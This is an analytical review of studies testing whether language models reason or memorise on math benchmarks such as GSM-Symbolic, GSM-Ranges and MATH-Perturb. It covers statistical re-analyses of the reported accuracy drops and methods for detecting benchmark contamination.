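Accuracy seemed to fall faster than the number of steps rose, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as support for the view that models match patterns. But they also note that a clause need not add exactly one step. The discount clause, for instance, requires the solver to compare the bill with $10 and then take off 25%, which is harder than applying another price band. Longer problems are more difficult for people too. A training experiment supports their view better. They trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one added clause, taken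 from templates that were not in the test. The model got slightly better at problems with one added clause and worse at problems with two, so the training had not taught it a method that extended to the harder problems.

The paper concludes that these models' reasoning is fragile and may be closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to logical reasoning. The small models' results are compatible with that, but o1-preview and GPT-4o kept nearly all of their accuracy when only names and numbers changed.

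### Numbers in the millions

GSM-Symbolic keeps its numbers close to those in GSM8K. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used larger numbers instead. They had found that 94.9% of the numbers in GSM8K and 98.0% of those in MATH are below 1,000, so high scores on these tests are weak evidence of how well models reason with larger numbers.

GSM-Ranges, a tool by Shrestha and colleagues, has six levels. At level 1, each number changes to another with the same number of digits. Level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and the range grows tenfold with each level, reaching 1 million to 10 million at level 6. In one problem, Judy teaches 5 dance classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday, with 15 students a class at $15 each, and makes $7,425 a week. At level 6, she teaches 3,124,213 classes every weekday and 7,832,129 on Saturday, with 25 students a class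 at $35 each, and makes $20,521,544,750. The class size and fee stay small because Shrestha and colleagues scaled only one side of each multiplication to keep the answers manageable.

To separate calculation errors from faulty reasoning, Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the working in each wrong response into a short program, flaws included, and then ran the program. If the program produced the right answer, the model had reasoned correctly but miscalculated or miscopied a number. If not, they counted the error as logical. They gave GPT-4o the problem's numbers but not its full text, because it tended to repair the reasoning when it saw the full text. In a manual check, 197 of 200 classifications were correct.

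They made 50 variants of 100 GSM8K questions at every level and tested nine models, plus o3-mini on a smaller set. The table shows the percentage of responses with each kind of error.

| Model | Logical, original | Logical, level 1 | Logical, level 6 | Calculation or copying, level 1 | Calculation or copying, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 18 | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 42.0 |
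| WizardMath 7B | 7 | 8.1 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17 | 14.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 | 13.5 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

For every model except o3-mini, most of the extra errors at level 6 were in calculation or copying, and the manual checks found few copying errors. GPT-4o lost 5.3 points between levels 1 and 6, almost all because of calculation errors.

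The rise in logical errors is harder to explain, since Judy's problem needs the same steps at every level. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that large numbers are unfamiliar to the models because training data contain few of them. This explanation doesn't depend on the models having stored the answers. They also found that when four of the models had 48 attempts at each question, at least one attempt used correct reasoning for 92% to 97% of questions at level 1 and 94% to 95% at level 6. So the models could produce the right method for large numbers, but did so less reliably.

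Level 1 is the closest to an ordinary substitution. Logical errors rose from the original questions by about 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and 4 for Mistral 7B, which Shrestha and colleagues see as a possible sign of contamination. They fell by about 2 points for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini, but with 100 original questions, 2 points is two questions. o3-mini got nearly everything right but wrote an average of 253 tokens on the original questions and 288 at level 1, possibly because it had seen the original questions before and needed less work to solve them.

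Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, also generated variants from templates and used a program to separate calculation errors from reasoning errors. They conclude that the models handled numerical variation badly, were not fully capable of producing valid reasoning steps, and often failed at arithmetic. The arithmetic failures are weak evidence of memorisation.

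### Edits that keep the method and edits that break it

A new number can also change which method works, even when the question looks almost identical. To find the last digit of 2¹⁰, a solver can multiply it out, get 1,024 and answer 4. The same method works for 2¹², which is 4,096. But multiplying out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ by hand is impractical, so a solver has to notice that the last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6. Since 1,000 is a multiple of 4, the answer is 6.

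For MATH-Perturb, Huang and colleagues had 12 doctoral students edit 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. For each problem, the students wrote a simple variant that the original method still solves and a hard variant that it does not. They kept the edits as small as possible and made sure that both variants had different answers from the original. Another annotator then checked each problem.

| Model | Original | Simple variants | Hard variants |
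|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The three reasoning models at the top lost almost nothing on the simple variants. All the models did much worse on the hard ones, but those problems need deeper mathematics, so a solver with no memory of MATH would also do worse on them. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much harder the variants are for people. Their headline loss for o1-mini, 16.5 points, is the gap between its scores on the simple and hard variants, and the drop from the original problems to the hard variants is 15.8 points.

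Better evidence of memorisation comes from comparing MATH's training and test problems. Huang and colleagues drew 164 problems from the training portion and 115 from the test portion. If a model has memorised training problems, simple edits should lower its accuracy more on those problems than on test problems. This happened for 13 of the 18 models. MetaMath-13B, for example, solved about 53 of the original training problems but only 12 of their simple variants, while on the test problems it went from 6 correct answers to 9. Differences in difficulty are unlikely to explain such a gap, because the same annotators edited both portions in the same way.

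The effect was small or absent for the stronger models. GPT-4o lost 8 points on the training portion and 1 on the test portion, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost slightly more on the test portion.

Huang and colleagues also read a sample of 20 wrong answers to hard variants and judged that memorisation caused 40% of the errors for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They counted an error as memorisation when the model applied a memorised technique without checking that it still fit. A model can make this error on some attempts at a problem and not on others. In 20 attempts at the version of their seating problem where the presenters speak in a fixed order, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the right answer half the time, and about 3 of its 10 mistakes came from treating the problem as the original one.

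In an earlier study, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) turned MATH problems into templates and found that models lost 58% to 80% of their accuracy when the numbers changed. Huang and colleagues did not see drops that large on simple variants for most of their models, and they say newer models have become more robust.

### Extra numbers instead of new ones

Some tests add an irrelevant number to a problem and leave the rest unchanged. The correct answer stays the same, so a model that had memorised it could still be right. A failure suggests that the model has trouble deciding which information matters, similar to when a model answers a neighbouring question in a long prompt.

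GSM-NoOp, part of the GSM-Symbolic study, adds one irrelevant clause to a problem variant. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. With clauses like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4% and Llama 3 8B's from 74.6% to 18.6%.

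Some of the clauses are less plainly irrelevant than the small kiwis. One problem asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but o1-mini and o1-preview both subtracted the donated items. People rarely mention a condition in a question unless they think it matters, so part of the drop in accuracy could come from models interpreting such clauses as a cooperative listener would.

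Mirzadeh and colleagues then added to the prompt eight solved variants of the same question that lacked the irrelevant clause. Phi-3-medium barely improved, from 29.4% to 30.2%. Mistral 7B, a much weaker model on ordinary questions, rose from 16.2% to 62.5%. Copying the steps of the examples gives the right answer on this test, so a model that imitates them closely can outscore one that uses all the information in the question.

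Sun and colleagues varied the amount of irrelevant text they added to a problem, from one sentence to twice as many sentences as the problem itself had. For instance, they added "He runs 60 meters each sprint" to a problem about the profit from renovating a house. The added sentences with numbers came from other GSM8K problems, and those without were general statements.

| Model | Original GSM8K | One sentence with numbers | Twice the original number of sentences, with numbers | Twice the original number of sentences, without numbers |
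|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.41% | 95.74% | 93.93% | 96.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.19% | 95.15% | 94.05% | 95.50% |
| GPT-4o | 96.28% | 94.31% | 92.16% | 95.22% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.09% | 84.46% | 67.32% | 90.21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63.53% | 47.46% | 11.98% | 39.58% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that models are extremely sensitive to numerical information. But the added sentences differ in more than their numbers. A line from another word problem is easier to mistake for a premise than a general fact about history or physics. Even at the heaviest level, where two thirds of the text belongs to other problems, o3 answered almost 94% of the questions correctly.

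### Substitution in 2026

Kutakh ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, on 1,000 variants from GSM-Symbolic and on the original question behind each. The model attempted every problem in three ways: reasoning in words, writing a single program, and writing and running code one step at a time with a chance to correct errors.

| Method | Original | Variants | Drop in points | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
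|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.3 | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 1.7 | 31 | 14 |
| Code in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 1.4 | 25 | 11 |

Running code did not remove the drop, so harder arithmetic probably did not cause it. The differences between the methods were not significant (p = 0.096). By contrast, Kutakh reports that accuracy on GSM-Hard, an older version of GSM8K with large numbers, fell by about 70% for reasoning in words and by 14.3% for programs. Kutakh suggests that current models do grade-school arithmetic reliably without help, so their remaining mistakes come from misreading the problem, which writing a program does not correct.

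The sign test from the Math-RoB analysis gives a p-value of about 0.01 for reasoning in words, which had 18 losses and 5 gains. That overstates the evidence, because the 1,000 variants come from only 100 templates and variants of one template tend to fail together. Both methods that used code failed on 9 of the 11 variants of a problem about corn and cannoli, although Haiku had solved the original almost every time. In that problem, Allan buys 60 cannoli "and 40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", which could mean the 60 he has just bought or the 100 he now owns. On another problem, all three methods gave about 162 every time, but the answer on file was 342. Kutakh attributes this to a failure of understanding, but when every method agrees on an unexpected number, the answer on file should be checked too.

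In a smaller test, reported in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) changed some of the digits in 85 algebra story problems and told five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to reply with only the final answer. In one problem, George rides out of town at 20 miles per hour, walks back at 3, and takes six hours, so the distance is 360/23 miles. With speeds of 10 and 2 and a trip of five hours, it is 25/3 miles. The researchers report that accuracy fell on the altered problems, though they describe the gaps as modest. Models make more errors in any calculation when they can't write out the steps, so the result is weak evidence of how the models perform when they can show their working.

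*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) reports GSM-Symbolic scores for the larger models of 2026, from new runs made through a service that gives access to several companies' models.

| Model | Standard variants | One clause added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 94.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning setting | 78.2% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning setting | 26.4% | 10.5% |

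Ni interprets these results as differences in how well the models apply their number skills in story problems. Some of the scores are implausible as measures of mathematical ability. Claude Opus 4.6 does better on the harder problems than on the standard ones, and its 75.7% is far below the 91.7% that GPT-4o mini scored in 2024. Gemini 3 at its minimal setting scores close to Gemma 7B, a small model that got 25.6%, even though Ni found that the same setting scored 92.5% on basic number tasks. A fault in extracting the answers, or responses that stopped early, would produce scores like these.

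Ni gives no scores on the original questions, so the accuracy drop cannot be calculated. But GPT-5.4 scored high enough on the standard variants that its drop there could be at most 3.2 points, even if it answered every original question correctly.

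## Statistical re-analysis of the number-substitution results

GSM-Symbolic compares a model's accuracy on 100 base questions with its accuracy on 5,000 variants of them, and most of the drops it reports are smaller than 8 points. To interpret a drop of that size, we need to know how much a score on 100 questions can vary by chance.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error estimates how far a score on the sample typically falls from the score on the whole pool. When each answer is simply right or wrong,

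standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 points, and a 95% confidence interval of about two standard errors either way, from 84% to 96%. If it then scores 87% on the variants, the gap is one standard error, and the base questions may just have happened to suit it. Drops of 2 to 4 points are therefore weak evidence of anything.

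*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that error bars from the normal-approximation formula are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. For a model with 98 right answers out of 100, the formula gives an interval of 95.3% to 100.7%, which includes impossible scores. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 93.0% to 99.5%.

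### Why 50 variants of a template are not 50 questions

With 5,000 variants and 90% accuracy, the same formula gives a standard error of only 0.4 points. But it assumes that the answers are independent, and variants of one template require the same steps. If a model always solves 90 of the 100 templates and never solves the other 10, its 5,000 answers give no more information about its accuracy on new templates than one answer per template would, and the standard error is 3 points again.

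Real models fall between these extremes. Długosz and colleagues counted the templates on which a model got the base question and all 50 variants right, or all of them wrong. Gemma 2 27B had 56 such templates out of 100. If its answers had been independent, then with its accuracy of 87.6% it would have got all 51 right on roughly one template in a thousand.

Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

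(clustered standard error)² = (ordinary standard error)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here s is the score on one answer, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all pairs of different answers from the same group. If the answers in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. For Anthropic's models, the correction made the error 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which contains the same grade-school problems in several languages, and 3.05 times as large on DROP, where several questions share a passage of text. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, researchers still mostly report scores without error bars.

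Comparing each base question with its own variants avoids part of the problem, because a hard template lowers both scores. Miller therefore recommends analyzing the differences between paired scores. But each template has only one base question, so the base score stays noisy however many variants a researcher generates.

### The first critique and the reply

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested their drops for significance with a one-sample t-test, which treats the base score as exact and checks whether the mean of the 50 variant-set scores differs from it. Gemma 2 9B's 50 scores have a standard deviation of 2.99 points, so their mean has a standard error of 2.99/√50, or about 0.4 points, and a drop of 7.9 points looks highly significant. But the base score of 87% has a standard error of 3.4 points, which the test does not account for. By the same calculation, o1-mini's rise of 1.5 points would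 be a highly significant improvement.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, instead used Fisher's exact test, which accounts for chance variation in both scores. For 21 of the 25 models, they found no significant difference between base questions and variants. Gemma 7B, Phi-2 and an early Mistral 7B did significantly worse on the variants, and Llama 3 8B did significantly better.

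Two of those four results probably come from the apparent copying error in the GSM-Symbolic results. When Długosz and colleagues reran the models, Gemma 7B's drop shrank from 24.4 points to 0.3, and Llama 3 8B's gain of 13.6 points became a drop of 7.6. They suggest that the model files or small details of the prompt may have differed between the studies. But the largest disagreements between the two studies, on base accuracy, variant accuracy and the drop, all involve models from the five pairs with identical variant scores, which suggests that the copying error is the cause.

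Ivanova and colleagues also tested for a trend across models with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size and checks whether the drops outweigh the gains. Because related models are not independent, the test included only one from each of seven families. The p-value was 0.047 with the largest model of each family and 0.078 with the smallest. They consider this weak evidence of a general decline.

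The re-analysis found nothing remarkable in the variation between sets, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had presented as a sign of fragile reasoning. If each answer were an independent draw with a 79.1% chance of success, Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores across 50 sets would typically differ by about 18 points, more than the observed gap of 12. Scores also varied more on the problems with added clauses, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign that pattern-matching had become harder. A simpler explanation is that the variance of a score is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer, so scores vary more as accuracy falls towards 50%.

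In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a grade-school problem will solve every version of it and someone who does not will fail every version, so it makes little sense to treat each answer as a draw with a fixed chance of success. Changing only the names leaves the arithmetic the same, so it should never change the outcome, but Gemma 2 9B failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved in their original form.

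This is good evidence that Gemma is inconsistent, but a model can be inconsistent without having memorised the questions. A model that makes random errors will fail some variants of base questions it solved and solve some variants of base questions it failed. If Gemma had memorised the base questions, the losses should outnumber the gains, which would lower its average score. In the experiment that changed only the names, average accuracy rose slightly.

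### Twenty models re-tested

Długosz and colleagues reran the original experiment on 20 of the 25 models and analysed the answers with a mixed-effects model. Researchers in psychology and linguistics use such models because their experiments have the same difficulty. If an experiment reuses a few dozen words, an effect may belong to those words rather than to language in general. The formula is

Correct ~ Variant + (1|template).

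It means that the chance of a correct answer depends on whether the question is a variant, and that each template has its own starting level of difficulty. Written out, this is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × Variant + u,

where p is the chance of a correct answer, Variant is 0 for a base question and 1 for a variant, a is the general level, and u is the adjustment for the template. The number b measures how much harder the variants are, once the differences between templates are taken out.

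Długosz and colleagues report b as an odds ratio, e^b. A template that a model solves 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and an odds ratio of 0.5 would halve them to 2 to 1, or 67%. A template solved 99% of the time would fall only to about 98%. Since models solve many templates almost always or almost never, an odds ratio of 0.5 typically corresponded to a drop of about 8 points in overall accuracy in this experiment.

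To estimate the uncertainty in b, they used a bootstrap over templates. In each of 2,000 repetitions, they drew 100 templates with replacement from the 100 available, included each template's base question and all its variants, and refitted the model. Because they resampled whole templates, the spread of the estimates reflects the dependence between variants of the same template.

Eight of the 20 models, shown in the table, had a significant drop. A quicker method, which estimates the uncertainty from a single fit, would have added two more. An odds ratio below 1 means the model did worse on variants, and the last column adjusts for the size of the numbers.

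| Model | Base questions | Variants | Odds ratio (p-value) | Odds ratio allowing for number size (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 (< 0.001) | 0.31 (< 0.001) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
| Gemma 2B (first generation) | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
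| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |

Twenty tests at the 0.05 threshold produce one false alarm on average if no model has a real drop. The Holm–Bonferroni correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19, and so on. Phi-3.5-mini's p-value rises from 0.013 to 0.25, and only Phi-2's drop remains significant.

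The other 19 models may also have had real drops. No model that lost less than 6.8 points reached significance even before the correction, so the experiment could easily miss a real drop of 5 points. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop was 5.3 points, close to the 5.9 points originally reported for the same models. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all 20 models answered the same 100 base questions. If those questions are a little easier than their variants, every model will tend to lose accuracy.

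### Larger numbers in the variants

The base questions do seem to be easier in one respect. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in a question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the integers written in digits. A question with 4, 20 and 150 scores

log 4 + log 20 + log 150 = 0.60 + 1.30 + 2.18 = 4.08,

and one with 8, 45 and 620 scores 5.35. Each extra digit adds about 1. The original problem about Sophie's toys, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, scores 5.14, while the variant with 64, 47, 88 and 355 scores 7.97.

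The re-analysis compared the integers in the base questions with those in the variants using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.12 (p < 0.001). For example, 60% of the integers in the base questions might be below some value, compared with about 48% of those in the variants. The p-value is probably too small, because the test treats every integer as independent, a mistake that the mixed-effects model avoids. The shift itself is plausible, because Mirzadeh and colleagues write that they had to widen the ranges slightly to generate enough variants.

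Długosz and colleagues say the shift contradicts the original paper's statement that "the range of numbers does not increase significantly", but the two groups counted different things. Mirzadeh and colleagues were describing the number of digits in the final answers. They acknowledged that the variants had more three-digit answers but considered this harmless because Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3-medium did sums of that size almost perfectly.

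Other models may be less reliable. Ivanova and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini and Llama 3 8B Instruct bare additions such as 147 + 562 and used the results to predict how often each would get all three operations in the toy problem right. Phi's predicted accuracy was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original numbers. This 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points that Phi lost in the original study. For Llama the difference was 0.8 points. The estimate covers a single template, and a model may make fewer errors when it writes out a full solution.

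Długosz and colleagues then added number size to their own analysis:

Correct ~ Variant + number size + (1|template).

Larger numbers significantly lowered accuracy for four of the eight models. After controlling for number size, the drop in accuracy from base questions to variants remained significant for four models. After correction for multiple tests, it was again significant only for Phi-2.

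The odds ratios suggest that number size matters less than these counts imply. Phi-3.5-mini's moved towards 1, from 0.33 to 0.59, so number size could explain much of its drop. Gemma 2B's only rose from 0.42 to 0.49, and it lost significance mainly because its p-value was already close to the threshold. Averaged over the eight models on the logarithmic scale, controlling for number size removes about a fifth of the effect. But the control leaves out decimals, fractions, numbers written as words, and whether a sum requires carrying, so a finer measure might account for more of the drop.

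### Four other prompt formats

Every solved problem in the original prompt contains the phrase "Let's think step by step". To see whether the drop depended on this format, Długosz and colleagues gave the eight models the same problems with the solutions rewritten in four ways.

- The simple wording drops the phrase and introduces each calculation in plain terms, such as "First, calculate the total cost of the bagels".
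- The structured wording lists the three known quantities under "Given", states what to find, and then solves the problem.
- The simple code format is a short Python function that stores 23, 5 and 3 as variables and returns the result, so that the computer does the arithmetic.
- The structured code format adds the "given" and "to find" parts to the function as comments.

The table averages their results over the eight models.

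| Format | Base questions | Variants | Models with a significant drop (uncorrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 45.6% | 8 |
| Simple wording | 43.8% | 39.7% | 2 |
| Structured wording | 47.8% | 44.5% | 1 |
| Simple code | 54.6% | 55.1% | 1 |
| Structured code | 56.3% | 54.9% | 0 |

The drop shrinks in every format, but for different reasons. When the models wrote code, they did about as well on the base questions as before and 9 points better on the variants, as we would expect if arithmetic had been holding them back. With the two new wordings, the drop shrank because they did worse on the base questions and no better on the variants. This would happen if the original format had given them some advantage on the base questions, through familiarity or luck.

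Chance probably played a part. Długosz and colleagues chose these eight models because they had large drops with the original prompt. A large drop is usually partly chance, so some of it would disappear in any second test. Running the other 12 models on the new formats would have shown how much, but they did not do this.

### Different models, different failures

From the pattern of results in each format, Długosz and colleagues propose four explanations for five of the models.

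Arithmetic errors are the most convincing explanation for Phi-2's drop in accuracy. The drop was still significant with both new wordings but not when the model wrote code, and its accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6% with the simple code format. Larger numbers also lowered its accuracy in all three formats without code but in neither format with code.

One suggested explanation for Gemma 2B's drop is trouble with variable binding, which means keeping track of which number belongs to which object. The drop persisted with the simple wording and disappeared with the structured one, where the model lists each quantity before using it. But Gemma 2B solved only 21 base questions with the simple wording and 12 with the structured one, so the explanation depends on a few answers.

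The prompt format seemed to interfere with Llama 3 8B's ability to solve the problem. Its accuracy on the base questions fell from 55% to 21% with the simple wording and 16% with the structured one, and it often returned an empty answer. Długosz and colleagues compare this to a person doing two tasks at once and failing at both. The empty answers could also have occurred because the model, which was not trained to follow instructions, did not process the prompt as a cue to start writing a solution.

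The last explanation, reliance on learnt patterns, applies to Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B. Their scores dropped significantly only with the original prompt, and number size had little effect on them with that prompt. Długosz and colleagues reach this explanation by elimination. Neither drop remains significant after correction for multiple tests, and with the simple wording both models still lost 4 to 6 points, which was not significant. Długosz and colleagues also acknowledge that a drop that disappears in every new format could reflect sensitivity to formatting rather than pattern matching.

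Individual errors can be hard to assign to a single cause. In one variant of the toy problem, with 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all, the answer is 238 − 148 = 90. Mistral 7B Instruct added the three quantities and got 158 instead of 148, then subtracted in the wrong order (158 − 238 = −80) and concluded that the problem contained an error. Neither mistake looks like a memory of the original problem, whose answer was 14.

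### What the re-analysis overturns

The results no longer support the claim that changing the numbers lowers accuracy in practically every model. For most individual models, the drop could be due to chance, and where it is probably real, the causes differ. Accuracy varies between sets of variants no more than we should expect. These data don't support a general conclusion about whether language models can reason.

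An average drop of about 5 points in small open models remains after the re-analysis. Larger numbers explain some of it, and the rest could come from contamination, differences in difficulty that the measure of number size misses, or both. Phi-2's 20-point drop is well beyond chance.

Ivanova and colleagues also found that the drops after an irrelevant clause were statistically significant for all 25 models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a 2026 test of whether a sensible reader would ignore all of those clauses. Apple had not released the original questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses in the same style. With all the new clauses included, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as the models in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 clauses truly irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that an item had cost €12 the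 month before, because the problem then gave two prices. On the questions that passed, the models lost 0 to 2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero when the analysis resampled whole templates. A set of 117 questions is too small to rule out a loss of a few points. A second judge kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12% and often disagreed with the first, but the models still lost almost nothing on the clauses it kept.

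Długosz and colleagues re-tested 20 models, all from 2024 or earlier and with at most 27 billion parameters. They left out the four OpenAI models from the original study, partly because of the cost. In that study, GPT-4o's score had dropped by almost nothing, and distinguishing o1-preview's 3.3-point drop from chance would take a few hundred base questions.

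## Tests for memorised benchmark problems

Contamination is one possible cause of the accuracy drops that remain in small open models after the re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic. An accuracy drop can't confirm contamination, so some researchers have tested for memorisation directly, for instance by checking whether a model can recite a test problem or still gives the original answer after the numbers change.

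### Finishing a problem from its opening words

One MATH-500 problem asks how many integers n > 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cut the question off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and gave the fragment to two models. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question word for word, then worked through it to the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question, about divisors.

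Wu and colleagues ran a completion test on all of MATH-500 and several other sets. They showed the model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem, had it pick its most likely token at every step, and counted how often its ending matched the real one exactly. The table gives the results when the model was shown the first 60%.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
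| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version (100 problems) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench appeared after the Qwen2.5 models, and no model finished any problem from either. This is strong evidence that the two Qwen models had seen much of MATH-500 in training. When the models saw 80% of the text, however, they finished 4% or 5% of the LiveMathBench problems, probably because many problems end with a standard instruction about the form of the answer. Shorter openings are therefore a better test. Given only 40% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still finished 39.2% of the MATH-500 problems.

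The researchers also checked whether the model's continuation contained the correct answer. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 72.2% when it saw the whole problem. Llama 3.1 8B answered 2.4% of the truncated problems correctly, but it is a poor control because it solved only 1.6% of the complete ones. Its instruction-tuned version is a fairer comparison. It solved 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of the truncated ones, still far below Qwen's 53.6%. On LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 7% of the complete problems, so the completion rates are better evidence there than its 2% on truncated ones.

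A low completion rate is weaker evidence that a model has not memorised a benchmark than a high rate is that it has. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-14B's base model completed 43.6% of the problems, and the version trained further for conversation completed 7.4%. The further training probably taught the model to respond to a fragment instead of continuing it, and is unlikely to have erased the problems. A completion test could therefore miss much of the text a chatbot has memorised.

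These results matter for Math-RoB because all its questions come from MATH-500 and the models it tests include Qwen2.5-7B. This model may have filled some of the gaps in Math-RoB's missing-information test from memory. But a model that can recite a question may not be able to recite its solution, and a model that has seen a problem may still work it out.

Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates problems no model could have seen, by building random arithmetic expressions from the whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. The resulting set, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. When prompts lacked the special markers that frame a conversation, the Qwen2.5 models did best on three-step problems and gradually worse on longer ones, as we would expect from models that have to calculate.

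Other researchers had found that Qwen's MATH-500 score rose during reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for its outputs) even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues used RandomCalculation to investigate why. On this set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily when the rewards tracked correctness, but random rewards brought no reliable gain. They conclude that random rewards on MATH-500 had only helped the model retrieve answers it had already memorised.

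That conclusion is less secure than the completion results. The two sets differ in more than exposure, since one contains competition problems and the other long calculations with decimal answers. Much of the MATH-500 gain can also be explained more simply, by the model getting used to the conversation format rather than recalling answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on plain text and 50.6% with the conversation markers, and training mostly brought its score with the markers back up to the plain-text level.

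Differences in completion rates between models are similarly hard to interpret, because stronger models tend both to retain more text and to reason better. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports that, among nine models, those that completed more riddles almost word for word also solved more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.88. It presents this as a sign of retrieval, but differences in model strength would produce the same correlation. The results for single riddles are more useful. All nine models completed the one that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears", so a correct answer to it is almost no evidence of reasoning.

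### Contamination scores

Another method needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to a text. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, used such a method, called CoDeC, to check their test sets in October 2026. For each problem, they calculated how probable the model found the text on its own, then put other problems from the same set in front of it and calculated again:

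Δ = log p(problem, given other problems from the set) − log p(problem alone).

Problems in a set share a style, so seeing a few normally makes a new one easier for the model to predict, and Δ is positive. If the model has memorised the new problem, it can already predict the text well, and seeing the other problems may only make its predictions worse. The contamination score is the percentage of problems for which Δ is negative.

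| Model | MATH | GSM8K | GSM8K+ (altered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B (reference) | 14.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 28.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.2 | 34.9 | 0.0 |
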